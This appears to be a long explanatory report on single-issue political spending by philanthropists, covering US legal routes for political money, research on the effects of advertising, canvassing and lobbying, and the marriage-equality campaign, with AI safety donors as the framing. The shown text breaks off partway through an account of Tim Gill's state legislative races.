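# Single-issue political spending by philanthropists: what worked, what failed, and the lessons for AI safety donors

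## Donors, legal channels and how to judge a result

Single-issue political spending is money that a person or foundation puts into elections, ballot measures or lobbying mainly to change policy on one cause. In the United States, much of it began with wealthy donors who had paid charities for research, legal work or public education and came to believe that grants alone would not change the law. Six causes have records large enough to examine: marriage equality, climate change, gun safety, criminal justice, pandemic prevention and, in 2026, AI safety (the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence).

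### The donors

Tim Gill, who made his fortune with the publishing-software company Quark, set up a foundation for gay and lesbian rights in 1994, after Colorado voters barred anti-discrimination protections for gay people. About a decade later, he added a political arm that worked on state elections.

A group of large foundations funded the 2009–10 campaign for a federal cap on carbon emissions. Tom Steyer, founder of the hedge fund Farallon Capital, had funded university energy research with his wife, Kat Taylor. He left the fund in 2012 and started NextGen Climate, which backed candidates based on their position on climate change.

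Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York and the majority owner of the financial-data company Bloomberg, appears in two of the cases. Since 2011, his foundation has supported a campaign to close coal plants, and he is the largest funder of Everytown for Gun Safety.

The investor George Soros funded work on drug policy and sentencing through his Open Society Foundations for years before he put money into elections for local prosecutors. Charles Koch, an industrialist whose network mostly supports conservative and libertarian causes, funded groups that advocated for some of the same sentencing laws.

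Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came to politics from effective altruism, a movement that seeks causes where a dollar does the most good. In 2022 he financed a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money, to back congressional candidates in the name of pandemic prevention. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

AI safety fits the pattern less well. Philanthropists, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had funded research on AI risk for about a decade before anyone spent heavily on elections over it. But the best-known political gift of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*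 (2026).

Most of these donors ran a charitable programme on their cause before starting a political one. They differ from party megadonors, who care about many policies at once and give so that Democrats or Republicans will control a chamber, and from industries that spend to protect profits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups AI companies with such industries, including oil, pharmaceuticals and cryptocurrency, and puts giving by AI developers and a few executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million.

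That total includes Anthropic. The classification is defensible because a company that sells AI has a commercial stake in AI law whichever rules it asks for, even though Public First Action favours stronger safeguards on AI and the industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation. Other donors are mixed cases too, and the label fits their particular campaigns better than it fits everything they do. Soros and Bloomberg have given large sums to Democrats generally, Steyer and Bloomberg ran for president, and Bankman-Fried had a business interest in how Congress would regulate cryptocurrency.

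### Where a dollar can go

American law offers a donor five main routes.

| Route | What the money may do | Limit on the gift | Deductible? | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Education, research, some lobbying; no candidate work | None | Yes | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited lobbying; some candidate work | None | No | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Independent spending on candidates | None | No | Yes |
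| Direct gift to a federal candidate | Whatever the campaign decides | $3,500 per election (2025–26) | No | Yes, above a small threshold |
| Ballot committee | Campaigning on a ballot measure | None | No | Generally yes, under state law |

A charity is the cheapest route because each deductible dollar saves a donor in the top bracket up to 35 cents of federal income tax in 2026. In return, the charity must stay out of candidate elections. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* says the ban is absolute and covers endorsements as well as gifts to campaigns. Voter guides, registration drives and get-out-the-vote work remain legal if they show no bias towards a candidate. The ban dates from 1954, and some religious groups are now suing over how it applies to churches. In September 2026 the Justice Department told an appeals court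 that it largely agreed with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026).

Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities. The law attaches no number to that phrase, but a public charity can choose a numerical test instead. It may then spend 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $5 million budget could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the allowance can go on appeals to the public, as opposed to direct contact with officials. The charity pays a 25% tax on any excess and can lose its exemption if it persistently overspends. Chung cites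 an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test.

Many rich donors give through private foundations, which cannot choose the expenditure test, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, and which face separate taxes on lobbying. But charities can do a good deal of policy work that tax law does not define as lobbying. Non-partisan research does not count, nor does discussion of a broad social problem that leaves out specific legislation, though Chung notes that general appeals to the public have sometimes been treated as lobbying. Work on a ballot measure does count, because the voters are acting as legislators. A public charity may therefore campaign for a ballot measure within its lobbying allowance, but it may not spend any money supporting a candidate who backs the same policy.

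A donor who wants more than that gives up the deduction and gives to a 501(c)(4) instead. According to the IRS, such a group can make lobbying its main activity and can also support candidates, as long as candidate support is not its main activity. Nobody can say with confidence how much candidate support is too much. In September 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the standards the IRS had used to refuse an exemption to one such group, Freedom Path, were unconstitutionally vague. The law firm Steptoe notes that the decision applies only to Freedom Path and that a rider in federal spending law stops the IRS from writing a clearer standard. A group that does election work may also owe tax on its political spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller. It can avoid the tax by running its campaign work through a separate fund, according to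 the opinion in *Freedom Path Inc v. Lerner et al*, available on Justia.

Super PACs exist because of two court decisions in 2010, which popular accounts often treat as one. Before that year, a billionaire could already buy unlimited advertising for or against a candidate, as long as he paid for it himself and did not coordinate with a campaign. But federal law barred corporations, including incorporated non-profits, from doing the same with their general funds. The Supreme Court ended that bar in January 2010 in *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the ruling kept the disclosure rules and the ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

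Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a contribution to a group that does nothing else. According to the FEC, the court struck down the $5,000 cap on individual contributions to such groups but required the groups to register and report. *Citizens United* itself added little to what rich individuals could already do alone, but it led to this ruling, which let them pool money without limit. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax law, observes that *Citizens United* also gave 501(c)(4)s a clearer path into election work.

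Donors often combine these routes. A super PAC must name its contributors, but when a 501(c)(4) is the contributor, the public filing may show only the non-profit's name. Public First Action, for example, does not have to disclose its donors (Texas Tribune, 2026). But groups that buy certain broadcast advertisements close to an election must name some of their funders. Charities report large donors to the IRS, which generally keeps the names private. A federal appeals court upheld that reporting rule on 25 November 2026 (Beihl, 2026, *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*).

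Direct contributions are small by comparison. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 each for the primary and general elections, and a national party committee $44,300 a year, according to Inside Political Law (2025), a legal blog. States set their own limits for governors, legislators and prosecutors, and some set none.

Giving through parties became more useful on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The majority considered existing safeguards, including contribution limits and disclosure, enough to prevent corruption (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). In *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues still expect donors to keep using super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, because these can accept unlimited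 sums. These outside groups still face restrictions on coordinating with candidates. Parties also have a drawback for single-issue donors, because they will spend the money on winning seats, whatever the donor's cause.

Ballot committees campaign for or against ballot measures. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that government may not cap contributions to them, because there is no candidate for a donor to bribe. One donor can therefore pay for a whole campaign.

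Federal enforcement of all these election rules is currently weak. The FEC needs four commissioners to pursue penalties or issue formal advice, and it has two. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission has been unable to meet for more than a year and a half and has a backlog of over 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing them. Two nominees who would restore its powers were awaiting a Senate vote in early December 2026.

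### Three possible explanations

Three conditions may explain why some of this money preceded large changes in the law and some preceded very little change. Each is worth testing against the cases.

Issue salience is the weight voters give an issue when they vote, not which side of it they favour. A voter may support stricter gun laws and still choose a senator based on the economy. Low salience can help a donor, because a legislator can do what the donor wants with few people noticing. It can also make a campaign fail if the campaign relies on voters to punish politicians over the issue.

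Coalition breadth means how far a cause's backers cross party, ideological and organisational lines. A coalition with many member organisations is still narrow if they all belong to one political camp. Breadth should matter most where a bill needs votes from both parties, and much less in a state that one party controls. It can also weaken the bill, since each new ally may want something taken out.

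Spending strategy is the choice of target, instrument, timing and message for a given sum. Donors control it more than the other two factors. It is also the easiest to misuse as an explanation, because any winning plan looks clever afterwards. Judging a strategy fairly means considering what the donor could have known at the time and whether a similar plan failed elsewhere.

The three conditions affect one another. An obscure issue may attract allies from both parties because neither has taken a public position on it, and heavy advertising can end that obscurity. Six causes are too few to separate the effects of the three conditions cleanly with any statistical method. Comparing states or years within a single cause is more informative.

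### Four measures of success

The win rate is the share of backed candidates or measures that won. It is easy to calculate and donors like to quote it, but on its own it is almost no evidence of what effect the money had.

"Policy enacted" means laws, regulations and ballot measures that took effect, and it also counts hostile bills that a campaign stopped. This is closer to what a single-issue donor wants than the election of friendly legislators, who may never get to vote on the cause.

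Counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the spending. Durability is whether a policy win survives later elections, court rulings and repeal attempts. A campaign can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a legislature may well have passed a law because of the spending, only for the next legislature to repeal it.

A donor can have a high win rate without changing the result of any election. Suppose a donor spends $1 million on each of ten candidates. Without the money, eight would have won by 6 to 20 points, and two would have lost by 7 and 10. If the advertising moves every margin one point in the candidate's favour, the same eight win and the same two lose. The donor can truthfully announce that 80% of the candidates won, even though the spending changed none of the results.

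Suppose another donor spends the same $10 million, with the same one-point effect, on ten close races. Without her money, four of her candidates would have won and six would have lost, by 0.4, 0.8, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 points. With the extra point, the two who would have lost by less than a point win. Her win rate is only 60%, but her money changed who won two seats, at $5 million each.

Real donors do not know the margins in advance, so they have to use probabilities. For each race, they can subtract the candidate's chance of winning without the money from the chance with it, then add up the differences to get the expected number of seats gained. Raising a candidate's chance from 97% to 98% adds a hundredth of an expected seat, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds a tenth.

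Campaign Legal Center argues that election spending shapes what politicians do in office as well as who gets there. A legislator who would have won anyway may still feel grateful for the help, or fear that the donor will pay for an opponent next time. If so, the donor with the 80% win rate may have bought some influence after all, but showing this would take evidence that legislators' votes or bills would otherwise have gone differently, which the win rate doesn't provide.

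### Traps in the record

The most obvious mistake is to credit a group's spending for the wins of candidates who were already safe. Groups can back such candidates without meaning to deceive anyone. A group that has to raise money again next year has good reason to be seen with winners, and a candidate who is well ahead may be the one most willing to meet a donor. Polls and forecasts from before the group spent its money are a useful check. The margin of victory is also useful, because spending that shifts the result by one point cannot explain a twelve-point win.

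National swings are harder to spot from inside a single campaign. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, so a donor who had backed mostly Democrats in competitive races that year would tend to have a good record whether or not the donations helped. A donor who backed the same kinds of candidate in 2014, a strong Republican year, would tend to have a poor one. It is better to compare the donor's candidates with others of the same party, in similar seats and in the same year, whom the donor did not support. This is still imperfect because donors choose candidates for reasons that may themselves predict victory.

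Accounts of these campaigns also often come from people with a stake in how they are judged. Foundations commission evaluations of their own grants, and the staff of successful campaigns write books and give interviews. Failed campaigns produce fewer of either, so readers may not learn that they used the same tactics as the winners. Opponents have reason to exaggerate the effect of the money, because a defeat is easier to explain to supporters if they can blame a billionaire's spending. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, has an interest in describing that money as powerful. Readers can partly check its $180 million total against public filings. Its statement that super PAC spending can decide a close race is plausible, but testing it requires studies that compare similar voters or similar races with and without the spending.

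## What research finds that political money can buy

Political scientists have run dozens of comparisons of that kind, many in real campaigns. The effects vary so much by type of contest that a single average for all political spending would mean little. Spending seems to persuade the fewest voters per dollar in the elections that attract the most money.

### Persuading voters in general elections

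*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising, and added nine new ones. In a typical field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters on a list a campaign will contact, then compare their votes with those of the other voters on the list. Because the choice is random, existing differences between the two groups should not explain the result.

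Across the 29 estimates from the last two months of general election campaigns, the average effect of contacting voters is 0.13 percentage points of vote share (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

Voters may throw political mail away, so face-to-face conversation should work better, but the eight earlier tests of personal contact were too imprecise to tell. During 2015 and 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation whose canvassers asked people which issue mattered most to them and then made the case for a candidate on that issue. The average effect on general election votes was again zero. The canvassers had shifted votes in a 2015 primary and a special election, so they were capable of persuading voters.

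Campaigns that test their advertising early can easily overestimate its effect on the election, because early effects fade. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before an election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, although the confidence interval just includes zero. This effect did not last. In one randomised test, television advertising moved voters by 5.4 points at first, but a later measurement put the effect at −0.2. A donor who polls voters a week after a summer advertising campaign may therefore find a real effect that will disappear by November.

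Kalla and Broockman did find an exception. Persuasion can work when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side invests heavily in finding the voters who would object to it. Working America ran early experiments to find such voters in several states. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), the same researchers' summary for practitioners, reports that targeting these voters in one state produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. In other states, there were no such voters. A single-issue donor could use this approach only if the candidate's position on that issue were clearly unpopular, and would need time and skill as well as money to find the right voters.

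### Television, and why smaller races respond more

An average close to zero could still mean a small effect, and the two television experiments in the final two months of a general election were far too imprecise to detect one of half a point. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and a co-author looked for such an effect in a much larger dataset of county results from more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They compared neighbouring counties in the same state on opposite sides of a television market boundary. Such counties tend to have similar voters but see different amounts of campaign advertising. They also checked whether advertising in a future election appeared to affect the current one. It didn't, which makes it less likely that campaigns were just advertising where they were already gaining.

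| Office | Vote share gained from a lead of 100 ads (points) | Gain from moving from an extreme ad deficit to an extreme ad lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

The researchers estimate that one extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At the Senate price, $2 million adds 10,000 votes, or half a point of vote share in a state where two million people vote. If all 10,000 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin moves by one point.

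This estimate is generous to donors for several reasons. It applies only to an advantage in advertising, so an opponent who matches the $2 million wipes out the gain. It also uses prices from past elections. And stations must offer candidates their lowest rate in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay market rates. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, Vavreck said the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race.

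Advertising probably has more effect in smaller races because voters know less about the candidates. In the surveys that Sides and his co-authors used, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20% to 40% could not rate candidates for the House or Senate. In another set of surveys, nearly half could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. These voters may first learn about a candidate from an advertisement. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the advertisements worked by raising turnout among one party's supporters.

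Primaries also remove party labels as a way to choose between candidates. A Democrat choosing among five Democrats cannot rely on party loyalty, so a mailing or an endorsement can have more influence. Turnout is low too, which makes a given number of votes a larger share of the total. Five thousand votes is 10% of a 50,000-vote primary but only 0.25% of a two-million-vote general election.

Primaries are probably easier to influence, but the theory behind this is stronger than the data, and nobody can say how much easier they are. Kalla and Broockman's seven estimates from primaries average 4.5 percentage points and range from 0.4 to 42. They describe the effect as clear and significant, but their confidence interval includes zero, running from −1.4 to 10.4.

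### Ballot measures

The experimental evidence is firmer for ballot measures, which also appear without a party label. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points across 23 estimates, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Twelve of the estimates come from an experiment by Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton, who randomly chose which precincts would receive a group's mail. Those twelve effects ranged from slightly below zero to 2.8 points, and nine were statistically distinguishable from zero.

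Older studies of total spending had suggested that money against a ballot measure works, while money in favour has little effect. A donor who believed them would pay only to block measures.

Campaigns tend to spend more when they are worried about losing, so comparing spending with results can hide the effect of money. Suppose one measure starts with 65% support. Its backers see no need for a big campaign, spend $1 million and win 64% of the vote. Another starts at 48%, and its backers spend $10 million and finish with 52%. The second measure had ten times the "yes" money and a much lower "yes" vote, yet the $10 million may have gained four points and turned a defeat into a victory.

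De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011) accounted for this problem in a study of California initiatives and found that spending on both sides mattered, with "yes" spending about as effective as "no" spending. Thomas Stratmann had reached a similar conclusion in 2006. Most of this research concerns citizen initiatives in California, an expensive state with unusually long ballots, so the findings may not fully apply to a small state with a single measure.

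A gain of three points changes the result only when the vote is close. New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy*, which draws on campaign finance data and interviews with practitioners, concludes that money has the most influence in getting a measure onto the ballot and does not reliably decide the vote. Even so, ballot measures have a large advantage for a single-issue donor, because a measure that passes becomes law.

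### Lobbying

The standard study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues. They picked 98 issues at random and followed each for four years. The random selection matters because researchers who choose their own cases tend to choose famous fights. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff and studied 20,000 lobbying reports, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine.

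Baumgartner and his colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side" and added up each side's resources, including money, staff, members and well-connected lobbyists. The side with more of a given resource got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. That is close to chance, and Baumgartner told the magazine that the researchers "were all shocked."

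Part of the explanation is that rich groups seldom fight alone or unopposed. A wealthy trade association may have poor consumer groups as allies, and they win or lose together. When one side brings in more lobbyists, the other often does too. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. In those 19, the better-resourced side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy and five of the twelve where it wanted change.

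Existing policy was hard to shift in any case. On about 60% of the issues, nothing had changed after four years.

"Weak predictor" is a fair description of these correlations, but it can make lobbying sound more hopeless than it is. Baumgartner and his colleagues also estimated that when a side seeking change moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, its chance of at least modest success within two years rises from 17% to 32%. Doubling the odds of a federal law would be an excellent purchase for a donor, but the estimate does not show that the resources caused the success, since groups put more effort into fights they think they can win. After four years, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

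The president's position mattered more than money. The chance of policy change within two years was 24% when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was. Having allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials was also more consistently associated with success than money was.

Unlikely allies helped less reliably. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought each other over prices, together persuaded Congress to put more money into AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance. Telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to campaign against a 3% telephone tax, but the campaign failed.

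Wealthy interests may still have considerable power despite these findings. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares this result with research by Martin Gilens, who found that a select few interests do tend to get the policies they prefer. Both findings can be right, because interests that won in the past already have favourable laws and spend much of their money keeping them. A study of attempts to *change* policy will miss much of that earlier success. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have gone back to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the original winners are still winning.

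### Quiet issues and noisy ones

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, along with the politics of executive pay. He found that company managers largely wrote the rules when the public paid little attention, and that their influence fell as public attention rose. Their influence came from their lobbying capacity and from legislators' deference to them, not from campaign donations.

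He compared cases, so he could not measure the size of the effect. But a larger European data set suggests the same. *When and why does business lose* covers the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other non-state actors on European Union proposals. Business often lost ground once the European Commission had proposed a new law. It defended itself best when there was little controversy and few groups took part.

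Baumgartner and his colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed. This is compatible with Culpepper's account, because they measured how often policy changes, while he asked who shapes the change. Congress might amend obscure laws and famous ones at the same rate, with lobbyists drafting the obscure amendments.

Low public attention therefore helps whoever has the experts and the access. If a donor's main opponent is an established industry, low attention will usually favour the industry. If nobody is organised on the other side, a small team of specialists may make a lot of progress before anyone notices. Public attention can also change during a campaign. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a collection of later research on Culpepper's idea, treats it as something people create rather than a fixed property of an issue.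 After a decade of populist politics, Culpepper (2021) judged in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that quiet lobbying was still alive and well.

### Conversations that change minds

A donor might also try to change what voters think about an issue rather than a candidate. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), published in *Science* in December 2014, seemed to offer strong evidence that this was possible. It reported on 41 canvassers who talked to 972 voters about same-sex marriage. Both gay and straight canvassers supposedly changed opinions substantially at first, and a single conversation with a gay canvasser supposedly had a lasting effect.

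David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, wanted to run a version of the experiment. They could not understand parts of the design, and when they obtained the data, the results did not make sense, as Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* recounts. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015. McNutt (2015) explained in *Editorial retraction* that Michael LaCour had misrepresented payments to survey respondents and falsely named three funders, as his attorney confirmed. He also failed to produce the original survey data. His co-author, Donald Green, agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

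Broockman and Kalla then tested the idea properly on another subject. Canvassers, some of them transgender, spent about ten minutes talking with voters about the struggles transgender people face. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead. Three months later, Retraction Watch reports, the first group was more accepting of transgender people than the second.

So brief conversations can have lasting effects, even though the study that made the idea famous was worthless as evidence. The 2016 experiment measured prejudice rather than votes, and no rival campaign spent months arguing back, so it does not show that the same method won votes for same-sex marriage. Canvassing is also slow. A canvasser who finishes four ten-minute conversations an hour would need 25,000 hours to reach 100,000 people, not counting time spent at doors that nobody answers.

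### What a single-issue donor should expect

In a Senate general election, even a huge lead in television advertising should change the winner only if the margin would otherwise have been about two points or less. A donor who backs candidates in several such races should expect to change very few results. The same money should have more effect in races for state office, and the most in primaries, especially for little-known candidates. Primaries should also bring some expensive defeats, because spending a large sum can make candidates known without making voters like them.

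Spending on a ballot measure should pay off when the measure starts near 50% support and its supporters are not badly outspent. If a measure starts at 40% and wins comfortably after a well-funded campaign, something besides advertising probably helped.

Lobbying campaigns are likely to look like failures for their first few years. They should do better when the White House supports them, or at least doesn't oppose them, and when no organised industry stands to lose. A donor with these advantages has reason to avoid heavy public advertising, since it may alert opponents who had not been paying attention.

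These are predictions from somewhat old data. The field experiments end in 2016 and the television results in 2018. None of the studies isolates the effect of a super PAC devoted to one cause. They also leave out any effect of the spending on how politicians behave in office, which no experiment on voters could measure.

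## Marriage equality: a shared plan and targeted state races

No American state allowed same-sex couples to marry in 2000, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges* on 26 June 2015 required every state to do so. Philanthropists often cite the campaign for marriage equality as one of their greatest successes. Foundations paid for a national organisation and a common plan, while Tim Gill and other donors tried to remove hostile politicians from state legislatures.

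### An offer nobody matched

Same-sex marriage looked unlikely to succeed as a cause in the 1990s. In 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban on same-sex marriage was presumptively unconstitutional, and opponents responded across the country. Congress denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages in the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996. Hawaii's voters amended their constitution in 1998 to undo the ruling, and by 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising same-sex marriages. The large gay-rights groups mostly prioritised other problems, such as discrimination at work, and some activists thought marriage was a patriarchal institution that gay people should avoid.

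In 2000 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a Californian family foundation, asked Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at the gay-rights group Lambda Legal, how it could best help the movement. Wolfson wanted an organisation that would work only on marriage. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) reports that the fund first offered a $10 million matching grant over four or five years. Wolfson could not raise the match, so in 2001 the fund gave $2.5 million instead. Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in a footnote that he still needed to confirm some of these figures.

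Wolfson's own 2015 account, *Philanthropy's Role in the Marriage Win*, mentions only the $2.5 million. He wrote "We were wrong" about his hope that a grant from a respected foundation with no gay identity would bring in others.

The new organisation, Freedom to Marry, launched independently in 2003. Its annual revenue stayed between $1.2 million and $1.5 million until 2009, then rose to $4.9 million in 2011, $8.5 million in 2012 and a peak of $12.2 million in 2014. By 2015 it had raised nearly $60 million. About 80% of that (roughly $48 million) was tax-deductible money for 501(c)(3) public education, and 20% (roughly $12 million) was non-deductible money for lobbying and political work through a 501(c)(4). The Haas Fund kept giving throughout, and its *On the Cusp of Greater Equality* puts the fund's total spending on marriage at nearly $39 million over 14 years.

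Freedom to Marry received more than $45 million of its funding between 2011 and 2015. A national tracking poll had already shown majority support for same-sex marriage in August 2010, so the group's big budgets did not cause the initial shift in public opinion towards a majority.

### Holding the first state

In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and the first weddings took place the following May. Opponents set out, as they had in Hawaii, to reverse the ruling with a constitutional amendment, which first had to pass the legislature.

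Local marriage groups had very little money before the ruling. One organiser described the donations they received then as "take this and go away" money. Once they had a victory to defend, their coalition, MassEquality, could raise much more from individual donors, including Gill and the son of the New York hedge-fund manager Paul Singer. The 2004 campaign cost about $700,000 and included dozens of polls and more than half a million pieces of mail. MassEquality lobbied legislators to reject the amendment, then worked to re-elect those who did.

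Massachusetts legislators had reason to fear that supporting same-sex marriage would lose them their seats. In neighbouring Vermont, sixteen lawmakers had lost theirs after voting for civil unions, which give couples the state-law rights of marriage under another name. But Massachusetts legislators who supported same-sex marriage ran for re-election in 195 races in 2004 and 2006 and won every one, according to Freedom to Marry's *Winning the Freedom to Marry Nationwide*.

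The record of 195 wins out of 195 is weak evidence that the money saved anyone's seat, because state legislators usually win re-election. But a nervous legislator could conclude from it that a vote for marriage would probably not end his career. On 14 June 2007 the legislature voted the amendment down, after several members changed their minds and a new governor, Deval Patrick, lobbied hard.

### Ten, ten, ten and twenty

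Elsewhere the cause was losing badly. In November 2004, voters in eleven states passed constitutional bans on same-sex marriage, with an average of 70% voting in favour. Some Democrats blamed the issue for George W. Bush's re-election, and some leading gay-rights groups wanted to retreat.

A few foundations had started pooling their money that March through the Civil Marriage Collaborative. Its members included the Gill and Haas foundations, the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society. In its first year it made 19 grants worth $935,000 in ten states. In February 2005 its members met the leaders of the main gay-rights organisations at the Gill Foundation's headquarters in Denver. *Marriage Equality*, a case study by Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, reports that 26 leaders attended.

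A Rolling Stone profile of Gill, which Soskis quotes, gives the most colourful account. Rodger McFarlane, a six-foot-seven former naval officer on the foundation's staff, shut the conference-room doors and said that nobody would leave without a plan. In other accounts, the activists wanted the meeting because a single plan would help them raise money. Both may be true. The donors could not give orders to organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or the Human Rights Campaign, but groups that compete for grants have good reason to attend when the main grant-makers call a meeting.

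A working group finished the plan by June, with Matt Coles of the ACLU as chief drafter. It described what the country should look like before the movement asked the Supreme Court or Congress to settle the question:

| States | Goal |
|---|---|
| 10 | Full marriage |
| 10 | Civil unions, or a similar status with nearly all the rights of marriage |
| 10 | More limited recognition, such as domestic partnerships |
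| 20 | A large rise in public support and better local organisation |

The planners left federal action until last partly because a Supreme Court defeat could do lasting damage. The court had upheld Georgia's sodomy law in 1986 and took 17 years to reverse itself. A premature victory might also provoke a constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage, which Bush had endorsed in 2004. An amendment needs ratification by 38 states, so 13 supportive states could block it.

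The movement would therefore begin with lawsuits in states where it had the best chance of winning and where voters would find it hardest to overturn the result by ballot initiative. It would also push bills through sympathetic legislatures. Groups in states with little hope of winning marriage still had something to work towards, so they could more easily accept a plan that put other states first.

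Every major gay-rights group signed the plan, which ended most of the talk of retreat and gave the foundations a way to choose among applicants. The Civil Marriage Collaborative raised its grant-making to $1.5 million a year. After defeats in California in 2008 and Maine in 2009, it halved the number of states it worked in and required applicants to show polling before it funded them. It gave only to 501(c)(3) work, mainly public education, and its founders intended from the start to close it once the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018). By the end it had pooled more than $20 million and distributed it in 195 grants.

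Its 14 member foundations put their combined investment, including grants they made separately, at $153 million. That is more than the $120 million that Wolfson estimates philanthropists gave the whole marriage movement, so the two totals must use different definitions. It is hard to separate a grant for marriage from a grant to an organisation that works on marriage among other things. Soskis considers Wolfson's definition rather narrow. But he also writes that the Gill Foundation alone gave more than $300 million towards marriage equality, which is only plausible if that figure includes the foundation's giving to gay rights in general.

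### Tim Gill's state races

Gill's political donations grew from $300,000 in 2000 to $800,000 in 2002, $5 million in 2004 and $15 million in 2006. Almost all of the 2006 money went to state and local campaigns. The Dish's *The Antidote to HRC* (2007) quotes these figures from Joshua Green's profile in The Atlantic.

He and his adviser Ted Trimpa had looked at where gay donors were sending their money. More than $500,000 had gone to Barack Obama's 2004 Senate campaign, which Obama won by a landslide. Trimpa thought a fraction of that sum could have changed control of several state legislative chambers. "'Just because he's cute' isn't a strategy," he told Green, in a passage quoted in Tinmanic's *tim gill* (2007).

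State races were cheap, and Gill and Trimpa found that most anti-gay measures started in state legislatures. A constitutional ban on same-sex marriage often needed the legislature's approval before it could go on the ballot. Defeating a few legislators might therefore prevent a statewide vote that the movement would spend millions of dollars fighting and probably lose. Gill also wanted to stop politicians who were building careers on hostility to gay people before they reached higher office, which he called punishing the wicked.

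Danny Carroll, a Republican in the Iowa House, was a typical target. He had sponsored a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage and steered it through the House, the first step towards putting it on the ballot. The Iowa legislature was narrowly divided, so a few seats could decide whether the ban went any further (AKSARBENT 2010, reprinting part of Green's profile).

Gill's team looked for opponents like Carroll who were already vulnerable, then passed their challengers' names to a network of wealthy donors, who each gave directly to the campaigns. Where state law limits gifts to candidates, a network can give more to a race than one rich donor can. The donations appeared in public filings, but a list of unfamiliar out-of-state names does not show that a single team chose the race. *Outside gay-rights supporters quietly targeted Northwest legislative races in 2006* (2007), published by the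 Seattle news site Crosscut, reports the same pattern in Washington and Oregon.

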